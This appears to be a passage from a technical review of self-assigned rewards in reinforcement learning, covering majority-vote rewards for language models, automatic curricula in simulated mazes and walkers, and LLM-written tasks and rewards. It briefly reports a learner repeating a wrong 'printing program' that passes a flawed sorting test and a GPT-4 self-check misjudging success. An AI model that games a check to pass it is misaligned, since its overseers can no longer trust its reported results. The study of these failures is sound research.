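### The majority-vote reward

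The most widely studied self-assigned reward treats the model's favourite answer as the answer key. The model answers a question N times, and the reward for attempt i is

r_i = 1 if answer i is the most frequent of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

A model might give the same wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and many different rare answers the other 25%. If ties are split evenly, the wrong answer wins about 59% of votes with 16 attempts, 68% with 64 attempts and 97% with 1,000. Adding attempts makes the vote more likely to select the model's most common answer, which in this case is wrong.

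To see what training does with such a vote, take a large enough N that the wrong answer always wins. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the standard objective that rewards the model while penalising drift, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. If p is the probability of the majority answer before a round of training, the best the model can do in that round is

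p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the example develops as follows.

| Rounds | Favourite wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The average reward equals the first column of percentages, so it rises from 40% to almost 100% while accuracy falls from 35% to almost nothing. If the right answer had started at 40%, accuracy would have risen to almost 100% by the same arithmetic.

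### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the same answer wins the vote in every round and every update makes real progress towards the best policy for that round. The probability of the initial majority answer then approaches 1, and the remaining error eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round (e^(−1/β), or one half in the example, if every update reaches the optimum). The model keeps its original preferences among the different ways of writing out the winning answer. The final result therefore depends only on what the model favoured at the start, which makes this a pure case of sharpening.

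The proof needs a stronger version of the second assumption than the theorem states. The theorem requires only that each update make the majority answer more probable, but a probability can rise with every update and never pass 60%. The proof requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Its penalty also measures drift from the current model, which changes every round. If the penalty stayed tied to the original model, the optimum in the example would be 57.1% for the wrong answer, and further rounds would not change it.

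He and colleagues checked both assumptions by training on four questions separately, with 1,024 answers per vote. On each question, the majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. This supports the theorem for very large votes. Ordinary training uses far fewer answers per vote (their default is eight), and when the top answers are close in probability, a small vote can easily pick one that isn't the most likely.

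They also claim that all self-assigned rewards converge towards sharpening, but they fully prove this only for majority voting. They sketch a proof for several rewards based on the model's confidence, relying on the property that more probable answers earn higher rewards. Self-certainty, a popular measure that compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, lacks this property, so they leave it to a separate analysis.

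### Close races

With 16 votes, the right answer in the 40-to-35 example wins about 41% of the time. A few lucky wins early in training could make it more likely than the wrong answer, and the reward would then strengthen it instead. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely this reversal is.

They first treat each answer as having its own adjustable score, or logit. The gap between the two leading answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.13 in the example. Each vote pushes the gap up or down by chance, and any lead tends to grow because the leader wins more votes. The noise therefore matters mainly at the start, while the gap is small. Their lock-in law gives the probability that the runner-up ends up winning, for small steps and a close start:

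P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > gap / (σ√η)).

Y is a standard normal random variable, η is the effective size of each training step, and σ is the accumulated noise of the votes, calculated from the starting probabilities and the number of votes.

In one of their illustrations, with eight votes and a step size η of 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Since the noise grows with the square root of the step size, cutting η to a quarter doubles the gap relative to the noise, and the runner-up's chance falls to about 15%. Smaller steps make the initial favourite more likely to win, whether or not it is right. In simulations from this starting point, the lead had changed for the last time in 90% of runs long before the typical run locked in, with one answer at 95% probability.

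A real network has no separate setting for each answer. An update that lowers one answer's logit also moves the others, because they share parameters. As the unpopular answers lose votes, they can drag one of the leaders down with them, and Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. It adds a steady push to the race, which can make the initial runner-up the favourite. Their corrected formula adds the accumulated push B to the gap:

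P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > (gap + B) / (σ′√η)),

where σ′ is the noise recalculated for the network. Both B and σ′ can be computed before training from the starting logits and a measurement of how strongly the answers are coupled.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with ten options, using 500 questions for each of three language models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They fixed a set of forecasts in advance by simulating the votes and updates with the initial couplings. They scored forecasts by the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Their main group of runs excludes those with a nearly certain outcome and those in which a third answer could overtake one of the two leading answers. On this group, with the smallest Qwen model, the simulation scored 0.144, the corrected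 formula 0.146, and the formula without spillover 0.243, hardly better than the constant forecast. The simulation also scored better than a statistical model they had fitted to the outcomes.

These forecasts rank the questions well, but the probabilities are not fully calibrated, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that they are. The answers were single letters, with no chain of reasoning, and the training had no penalty for drift. The forecasts also cover only which answer will win, so judging whether training would help still requires knowing whether that answer is right.

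### A batch of questions

Each training update usually combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that if the errors on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the useful signals add up.

They found that a question's own label matters little. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but some correct attempts. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them.

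Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the update that true labels would have produced from the same answers:

G_vote = (1 − b)·G_true + E.

E is the part of the update perpendicular to G_true. The shrinkage b is the share of the true update lost through voting, and the misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of G_true. Shrinkage resembles a lower learning rate if b is below 1, whereas misdirection turns the update away from the direction of G_true.

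Their Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection for a batch of B questions, of which a fraction ε have wrong majority labels:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the true signals for single questions. The quantity ρ_e measures how much the errors point in the same direction across questions, and ρ_g measures the same for the true signals. Zero means no common direction. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and signals are equally large, and ρ_g = 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base.

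| Questions in the batch | R if errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors align as much as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors fade relative to the true signal as the batch grows, because their sum grows with the square root of the batch size while the signal grows in proportion to it. Errors with a common direction grow as fast as the signal, so no batch is large enough to remove them. Wilson and colleagues correctly conclude that the misdirection from unrelated errors vanishes as the batch grows, however frequent the errors are. But frequent errors can also push the shrinkage above 1, which makes the update point backward even when there is no misdirection.

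### What the gradients look like

To find out which kind of error majority voting makes, Wilson and colleagues recorded the gradient of every answer for five models before training, which is the direction the parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely. They could then use the same answers to calculate the update under any reward.

Even two updates computed with true labels point in different directions if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and compared the majority-vote update on one half with the true-label update on the other. They judged the agreement between these updates against the agreement between two true-label updates. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and corrected for chance differences between the halves.

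| Model | True labels against true labels | Votes against true labels | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

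Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. The interval is narrow for the smallest model, but the intervals for the two Llama models are consistent with an angle of 20 degrees or more between the expected updates.

The comparison also leaves out every question on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no signal there. A vote often still gives a signal on these questions, and it can reward a wrong answer to a question that the model never solves. When Wilson and colleagues restored these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

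In their most direct test, they flipped some of the true labels. When they chose the labels at random, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1 for error rates up to 30%, although the estimate at 30% was too noisy for an interval. They then flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The cosine fell to 0.77 at 10% and 0.29 at 20%. At 30% it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. A judge with a consistent bias towards short answers can therefore do far more damage than one that makes random errors at the same rate.

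The damage depends on the size of the errors and their direction relative to the true signal, as well as their degree of alignment. An off-the-shelf reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, made slightly more aligned errors than the length rule at 10%, yet its cosine was 0.98.

Majority votes also have to come from the current model. At step 20 of training, the original model's majority answers were right on 33% of the questions and the current model's on 35%. Yet the old labels delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current ones. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of labels will be.

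### True labels still end ahead

Although the two updates agree closely, training with true labels produced a better model than training with majority votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and by 26.2 with true labels. Voting mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently. The accuracy of the most frequent of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels.

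Training also changed some majority answers from wrong to right. Among the hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these had a right one after 20 steps of training with majority voting. That is nearly three times the rate of such changes when the researchers only drew new samples. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

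Part of the remaining gap may come from errors that accumulate between updates. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than a random walk. Doubling the batch did not close the gap on the hardest problems at step 10, as expected if the cause is something other than single updates pointing in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues do not determine the cause. Their runs were short and used a single model, from a family that can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

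### How noisy a judge can be

Random label flips are a special case of a judge that makes independent mistakes. Suppose a judge passes a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If r is the true reward, the judge's average reward is

f + (t − f)·r.

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant f, the false-positive rate, and leaves the true advantage multiplied by J = t − f, where t is the true-positive rate. A positive J shortens the expected update but keeps its direction. When J is zero, the judge provides no signal, and a negative J reverses the update. Wilson and colleagues prove the symmetric case, in which a fraction ε of all labels is flipped and the factor is 1 − 2ε, so if 30% of labels are flipped, the expected update keeps 40% of its length. Hwang and colleagues credit Rad and colleagues (2026) with a related account of GRPO under noisy rewards,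 in which one index separates learning from failure.

Accuracy is a poor guide to J if success is rare. The table assumes a learner that gets 5% of its attempts right.

| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | J | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.2 | 22% |

The judge that rejects everything is the most accurate of the three and teaches nothing.

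This threshold applies only if the judge is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. The sorting test from the first section starts with a J of about 0.98, because it passes every working program and about 2% of the others. But the wrong programs that pass are all instances of the printing program, so as the model writes it more often, a larger share of wrong programs pass and J falls. A high J measured before training therefore does not protect against an error that the learner can repeat.

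The same calculation applies to a majority vote on a single question. When the right answer wins, J is 1. In the 40-to-35 example, the most common wrong answer wins, so the vote passes no right answers and 40 out of every 65 wrong ones, and J is −0.62. A training batch mixes questions where majority voting is a perfect judge with questions where it is harmful.

### Where the accounts disagree

Wilson and colleagues and He and colleagues disagree about what changes the model's answer to a question. The sharpening theorem considers a single question and assumes that each update strengthens its majority answer. Wilson and colleagues found that in a large batch, a question's own label hardly affects the model's answer to it, so the assumption needs separate support for large batches. Their measurements do not refute it, though, because the model's favourite wrong answer and the right answer can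 both become more likely for a while as the other answers become less likely.

The two groups also mean different things by improvement. The theorem concerns the questions on which the model trains, while the corrected majority answers were on problems outside the training set. A model can become certain of a wrong answer to one question while getting better at others. He and colleagues saw this themselves when they trained a model on 32 questions, nearly all with wrong majority answers, and its scores on other problems rose (see "Experiments in which a language model supplies its own reward"). That result is hard to reconcile with the view that self-assigned rewards only amplify errors where the model starts out wrong, but it fits the batch account well.

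Hwang and colleagues' work overlaps with both. In sets of 64 questions that shared parameters, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, close to the forecast of 67%. Without sharing, it would have won 83% of the time. Other questions clearly influence the outcome, as Wilson and colleagues argue, but sharing did not stop individual questions from locking into one answer. The lock-in law also corrects the sharpening theorem when the race is close, because the initial majority answer may not survive.

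The main open disagreement is about how long the benefit lasts. Wilson and colleagues measured agreement between single updates in runs of 26 steps. Agreement at one moment does not show how training will end. The flawed reward in the padding example, for instance, helped only until the model was always checking its work. The runs by He and colleagues were much longer, and performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in their most stable setting. They regard collapse as a limit of self-assigned rewards in general. In Wilson and colleagues' account, collapse depends on whether the errors come to share a direction, which they did not measure over a run of that length.

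## Experiments in simulated worlds with a score kept by the simulator

An agent that assigns its own rewards may be wrong about whether an attempt succeeded. A simulator gives every attempt a true score, so experiments in simulated worlds can separately test the other part of self-evaluation, the agent's ability to judge which tasks would teach it most.

### Goals and self-play

Early systems measured a task's difficulty by having an agent try it. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach any point in a maze, with a reward only on arrival. The robot attempted each goal in a batch several times, and the program selected the goals it reached between 10% and 90% of the time. The program then trained a generative network to produce similar goals, and mixed in goals from earlier rounds so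 that the robot would not forget how to reach them. As the robot improved, the goals moved outward from the starting point. The robot learned to reach more of the maze than one that practised on goals drawn at random.

In asymmetric self-play, one agent sets a task by doing it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the two agents Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops. If actions in the world are reversible, Bob must return it to its starting state. Otherwise the program resets the world and Bob must reproduce the state that Alice reached. The rewards are

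Alice: γ · max(0, t_B − t_A), Bob: −γ · t_B,

where t_A and t_B are the steps each agent used and γ is here just a scaling constant. If Alice needs 5 steps and Bob needs 12, Alice earns 7γ. She earns nothing once Bob is as fast as she is, so she does best with tasks that are quick for her and still slow for him. After this practice, Bob needed fewer attempts to learn several tasks that the researchers set.

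OpenAI applied the idea to a simulated robot arm at a table in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (2021). Alice moves objects around, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. When Bob fails, Alice earns a reward and Bob also learns by imitating her recorded movements. The resulting policy could stack blocks and set a table in simulation, although nobody had trained it on those tasks. Every goal is achievable because Alice has just achieved it, which avoids the problem of the sealed maze, but Bob's curriculum cannot go beyond what Alice can do.

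### From POET to ACCEL

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let the worlds change as well. Their *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* pairs two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. It improves each walker on its own course by trying small random changes to the walker's network and moving towards those that score better. From time to time it alters some courses, discards the new ones that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and keeps the most unusual of the rest. It also tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better. POET solved courses that the same optimiser could not solve from scratch. Training on a direct progression from easy ground to the hardest courses did not work either. But each walker POET produced was specialised for one course.

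PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' method with a teacher and two students, aims to train a single student to handle any level. In their maze experiments, its students did better on unfamiliar layouts than students trained on random levels or by a worst-case teacher. But the teacher's task is hard to learn, because it places dozens of walls and then receives one number for the whole level, with no indication of which walls mattered. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, note that such teachers also tend to produce levels with too little variety, and that methods without a trained teacher usually beat them.

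Prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021, is one of these. It generates levels at random, scores each one based on the student's attempt, and stores the high-scoring levels in a buffer to replay later, with some preference for levels it has not used for a while. A "robust" version trains the student only on replayed levels. Random generation does not build on levels that scored well, so Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced ACCEL in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. ACCEL takes a high-scoring level, adds or moves a few obstacles, and stores the result if it also scores well. Like POET, it changes levels gradually, but it trains one general student.

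In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) reran these methods under the same conditions. The table gives the average success rate on 12 unfamiliar mazes and six types of walker terrain.

| Method | Mazes, 10,000 updates | Mazes, 20,000 updates | Terrain, 10,000 updates | Terrain, 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 23% | 41% | 6% | 3% |
| Robust level replay | 45% | 65% | 7% | 6% |
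| ACCEL | 54% | 60% | 29% | 34% |

In the mazes, ACCEL learns faster at first, but the difference at 20,000 updates is within the margin of error. Liu and Chen (2026) also found little difference between the two methods in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, where both scored around 80% on ten hand-made mazes. ACCEL has a clear advantage in walking, where most random terrain is far too hard for an agent early in training and ACCEL can start with easy terrain and edit it gradually.

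### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried automatic curricula on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its agents trained in XLand, a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds in which a program varies the landscape, the other players and the rules of the game. During training, a filter kept a proposed task only if the agent seldom scored highly on it, a simple control policy did badly on it, and the agent often did better than that policy. This excluded tasks that the agent had already mastered, that needed no skill or that were out of reach. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. These agents could score on nearly all the held-out games that the program generated, and the few exceptions were also impossible for people.

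AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), plays the same unfamiliar task several times in a row and keeps a memory of earlier tries, so it can improve without further changes to its network. DeepMind's researchers reported that it adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. They also found that two curricula, a simple filter and robust level replay, each beat uniform sampling.

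These projects showed that automatic task selection still helps with large networks and very many tasks. They provide less evidence about why it helps, because few groups can afford to repeat such large runs with one component changed. Researchers have made most such comparisons in small worlds, including a grid version of XLand.

### Whether the scores measure regret

Goal generation, self-play and POET measure difficulty through actual attempts. Level replay and ACCEL avoid most of those attempts by scoring levels with positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo, which both rely on the value network's predictions. Rutherford and colleagues checked whether these two scores track regret.

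Their main test world was JaxNav, where a simulated robot drives through an 11-by-11-metre map using distance readings from a laser scanner. They took the best student trained by level replay with maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. They then ran more attempts on every level and compared the maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss scores with the measured results. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that levels the student had mastered often scored as high as useful ones.

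They also examined the levels stored during training. Learnability cannot exceed 0.25.

| Source of levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels, unfiltered | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
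| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

Each row depends on the student in that run, so small differences mean little, but the proportion of learnable levels was hardly higher in the curated buffers than in an unfiltered random sample. The random levels had a mean learnability of 0.01, so nearly all of them must have had success rates close to 0 or 1. Since their mean success rate was 69%, roughly three in ten were near 0. The regret scores removed many of the levels the student almost never solved but kept the ones it had already mastered. This made them a rough test of whether a level could be solved, but a poor guide to what the student should practise.

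Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling For Learnability, counts the student's successes instead of using the forecast. In JaxNav, the program draws 5,000 random levels and has the current student attempt them without learning. It calculates p(1 − p) for each level, where p is the student's success rate, and keeps the 100 levels with the highest values. The student trains on these for 50 updates, and then the program draws a new set.

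To compare the resulting students, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each student ten times on every level, and picked the levels where that student did worst. They then reran the student on those levels, because some would have landed in the worst group through bad luck. The methods performed about equally well over all 10,000 levels, but students trained by learnability did clearly better on the worst ones. These students also did better in a version with four robots, where level replay and ACCEL did not beat random levels, and in the grid version of XLand, where they beat level replay. In ordinary grid mazes, most methods were about equal on hand-made tests, and the advantage appeared only in the worst cases.

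Two further experiments suggest that the score was the cause. Rutherford and colleagues replaced maximum Monte Carlo with learnability in level replay and ACCEL, and both improved. They also had a teacher approximate true regret by scoring each level as 1 − p and admitting only solvable levels, and its student matched the one trained with learnability. The same score did badly when unsolvable levels were included, because such levels score highest. So regret was a reasonable target in this world, and the problem was the learner's estimate of it.

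The exact formula mattered less. A rule that gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat every regret-based method in JaxNav and the XLand grid, though by a smaller margin than p(1 − p). Moving the formula's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 improved results slightly in JaxNav, but moving it to 0.99 made them much worse.

This result casts some doubt on the idea that a learner can direct its own training. The simulator scored every attempt correctly and the student's value network learned from those scores, but the network's forecasts were too poor to show where more practice would help. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is the robot's limited view, since very different levels can look alike from its position. Counting successes over repeated attempts avoided the problem. Later systems, including the one in *Dreaming in Code for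 Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), adopted learnability because of these findings.

### Levels that the student has never solved

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that selecting tasks by learnability also rules out feasible tasks that the learner cannot yet solve. Its method trains a classifier to estimate which settings are feasible.

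Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the usual grid maze. In most random layouts the student can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a few the door blocks the only path. Only these rare levels give the student a reason to learn to fetch the key. Students did poorly on tests that required the key, whether their training levels were chosen by learnability or by level replay with either of the standard regret scores.

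Their new score, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks for lost opportunities. Over a stretch of n steps, it takes

(highest total forecast at any point in the stretch) − (total forecast at its end),

where each total adds the rewards collected so far in the stretch to the forecast of what is still to come. The program averages this over stretches of different lengths and over the whole attempt. Suppose a student's forecast of success starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 as it nears the goal, and drops to 0.1 when it takes a wrong turn. With no discounting and no reward along the way, the new score for the stretch is 0.7. Positive value loss is zero, because it counts only outcomes that are better than expected.

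A forecast can also be high because it is wrong, so an impossible level could get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level. This protects the curriculum from impossible levels, but the new score, like learnability, also gives zero to solvable levels that the student has not solved yet. It still made level replay the best of the existing methods in the key mazes. Level replay draws from the same random generator as Sampling For Learnability, so the scarcity of useful levels cannot fully explain why learnability failed there. Mead and colleagues think it failed because it uses only the final outcome of each attempt.

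Dynamic environment generation also brings back the trained teacher, in a form that is easier to train. The teacher builds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it. The program can then link each piece of the score to the part the teacher had just built, and the teacher makes no choices about areas the student never visits. In ordinary mazes, this method did about as well as level replay, while a teacher that designed the whole maze in advance did much worse. In the key mazes, it outperformed all the other methods, and its lead grew as the training mazes went from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. However, the comparison measures training by student updates, and this method takes about four times as long to train as level replay or ACCEL, with little benefit in small mazes.

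The value network was useful as long as the simulator confirmed that each level could be solved, which qualifies the result of Rutherford and colleagues. The network's forecasts may contain information about where a student went wrong, and the older scores may have used the wrong part of it.

### Adding a second kind of error

TRACED, a method by Cho and colleagues, keeps positive value loss in each level's score and adds two terms. The first is the average error of another network trained to predict what the student will observe next. The second estimates whether training on a level helps with other levels, by measuring how far the scores of the next batch have fallen. Levels trained in the same batch share the credit, so the second term cannot distinguish a helpful level from one trained alongside it.

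After 10,000 updates, students trained with TRACED solved 66% of the maze attempts in the comparison above, against 54% for ACCEL. Robust level replay reached 65% with twice as many updates. TRACED took 13.8 hours and level replay took 31.8, so TRACED's advantage over level replay is mainly speed. On walker terrain, TRACED reached 36%, against ACCEL's 29% at the same point in training. In a shorter version of the four-robot JaxNav test, with three runs, TRACED did about as well as Sampling For Learnability without using extra attempts to measure success rates.

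The argument for including prediction error is weaker than the results. Cho and colleagues argue, with a proof, that it brings the score closer to true regret. The proof shows that prediction error limits the size of one missing part of the regret, but that part may be much smaller than the limit, in which case adding the full prediction error makes the estimate worse. Relying on prediction error can also cause the noisy-TV problem, though the test worlds contain little of the randomness that triggers it. Even so, when Cho and colleagues gave the term 100 times its normal weight, the share of mazes solved fell from 70% to 7% in that set of runs.

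How much each term contributes is also uncertain. The solved rate was 60% in one table when the weight of the prediction error was set to zero, but 40% in another when the term was removed.

### Checking mastery against a planned order

Liu and Chen asked how well a curriculum works if a person supplies the order of difficulty and the program only checks mastery. In their mazes, each path is a sequence of levels that starts with an empty room and adds one to five blocks at each step, up to a total of 60. The program follows many random paths at once. When the student's average return on a level passes a threshold, the program moves that path on to a harder level. If the student fails for too long, the program drops the path and starts another. The program did not estimate regret in the maze runs.

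This simple procedure averaged up to 98% on the ten hand-made mazes, compared with about 80% for ACCEL and level replay. On 1,000 random mazes the gap was much smaller (99.4% against just under 98%), and even students trained on purely random levels solved 95%. For walkers, random paths worked well early and then stalled. After about 8,000 updates, the full method switches to favouring levels with a high positive value loss, and it ended well ahead of both ACCEL and random paths alone.

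The program used true returns to decide when a student was ready to move on, which was enough in a world where adding blocks reliably makes a level harder. The estimate of where to improve became useful later, once the easy progress was over. Liu and Chen acknowledge that their method needs a known order of difficulty, so somebody would have to find one before using the method in a new field.

How much a curriculum adds also depends on what the random generator produces. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varied both the maze and the instructions, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When the generator drew mazes and instructions separately, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, since many instructions mentioned objects that were missing or out of reach. A student trained on these random pairs solved almost nothing. Level replay and ACCEL, using maximum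 Monte Carlo, gradually raised the share of solvable pairs in their buffers to close to 100%, and their students did well. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then restricted the instructions to objects present in the maze, which raised the solvable share of random pairs to 83.4%. A student trained on these pairs reached about 92% on the hand-made tests, matching both curricula.

This fits the buffer measurements in JaxNav. A score that mostly identifies solvable levels helps a great deal when such levels are rare, but very little when they are common. A large win over random sampling therefore does not show that a teacher has found the tasks its student would learn most from.

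### From small worlds to larger systems

Small mazes and walkers are good for finding out why a method works. Researchers can check whether a level is solvable, measure a success rate over as many attempts as they like, replace one score with another, and repeat the run with different random seeds. This control was needed to show that the regret scores were measuring something other than regret. But most of these comparisons use three to ten runs per method, and small changes in the setup can change a baseline's results substantially.

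Fast, automatically scored attempts are the hardest condition to reproduce outside a simulator. Rutherford and colleagues ran up to 25,000 environments in parallel, so measuring success rates added only a few minutes to a 42-minute run in single-robot JaxNav. With four robots, a run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. If each attempt takes a day of laboratory work or needs a person to judge it, repeating a task ten times to decide whether it is worth practising is seldom practical. The learner then has to rely on forecasts, which were the original source of the problem in JaxNav.

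Success rates also fall quickly as worlds differ more from those in the training range. After 10,000 updates, TRACED's students succeeded in 27% of attempts at mazes of 51 by 51 squares and 10% at mazes of 100 by 100. Liu and Chen's best walkers succeeded on 11% of terrains drawn at random from the full range of settings, nearly three times ACCEL's share, though many of the rest may be impossible for any walker.

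In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy in simulation and tested it on a physical robot hand. During training, they widened the range of each simulated physical property, such as friction or the size of the cube, whenever the policy did well at the edge of the current range. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy learned the finger movements. The physical hand solved the cube in 60% of trials when the scramble needed 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it needed 26.

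## Experiments in which language models write tasks, worlds and reward code

In most of the maze and walker experiments, the teacher could only choose values for settings that people had defined in advance, such as the position of a wall or the roughness of the ground. A language model can write a new goal in words, a program that builds a world, or a program that calculates a reward. It can also use what it has learned from text about games, robots and shops to guess which tasks are worth practising. But it can also write a goal that no agent can reach, or a check that accepts a wrong result. Some of these systems still measure success with a simulator that people built. Others use a language model for this too, which makes their results harder to interpret.

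### Interesting tasks, self-checked goals and generated rewards

An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can spend its time on endless trivial variations of the same task. *OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, used learning progress to find tasks the agent could learn, and a language model to pick the ones people would find interesting. The test worlds determined whether the agent succeeded. *OMNI-EPIC* (2025), by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, extends this approach by having a language model write the code for whole simulated worlds, including the function that determines success. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* points out that OMNI-EPIC looks for interesting behaviours one at a time and does not try to lead an agent towards a particular goal. Without a fixed outside task, it is hard to tell how much such an agent has improved.

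In *Voyager* (2023), by Wang, Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 plays the building game Minecraft by writing small programs. In separate prompts, GPT-4 proposes the next goal, writes a program to reach it, and judges from the agent's inventory and surroundings whether the agent has met it. Programs that pass this check are saved in a library for later use, while GPT-4's parameters never change. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which the game did not then contain, and once failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Still, the agent found 73% fewer different items when the self-check was removed. That count comes from the game rather than from GPT-4's judgement, so it is independent evidence that the check was useful, though it does not measure how often the check was right. The researchers also chose four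 items themselves, including a diamond pickaxe, and tested whether the agent could make them in a new world.

In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions, and a program trains a robot policy with each one. The program ranks the policies by the benchmark's own measure of success, such as how far the robot moved forward, and GPT-4 revises the reward that produced the best one. The generated rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka treated the benchmark's measure as the true score, both for selecting rewards and for the final comparison, so a policy that had been rewarded for the wrong behaviour would score poorly. Eureka therefore automated turning a definition of success into a reward that a robot can learn from, but people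 still had to supply the definition.

### Worlds written in code, with the game keeping score

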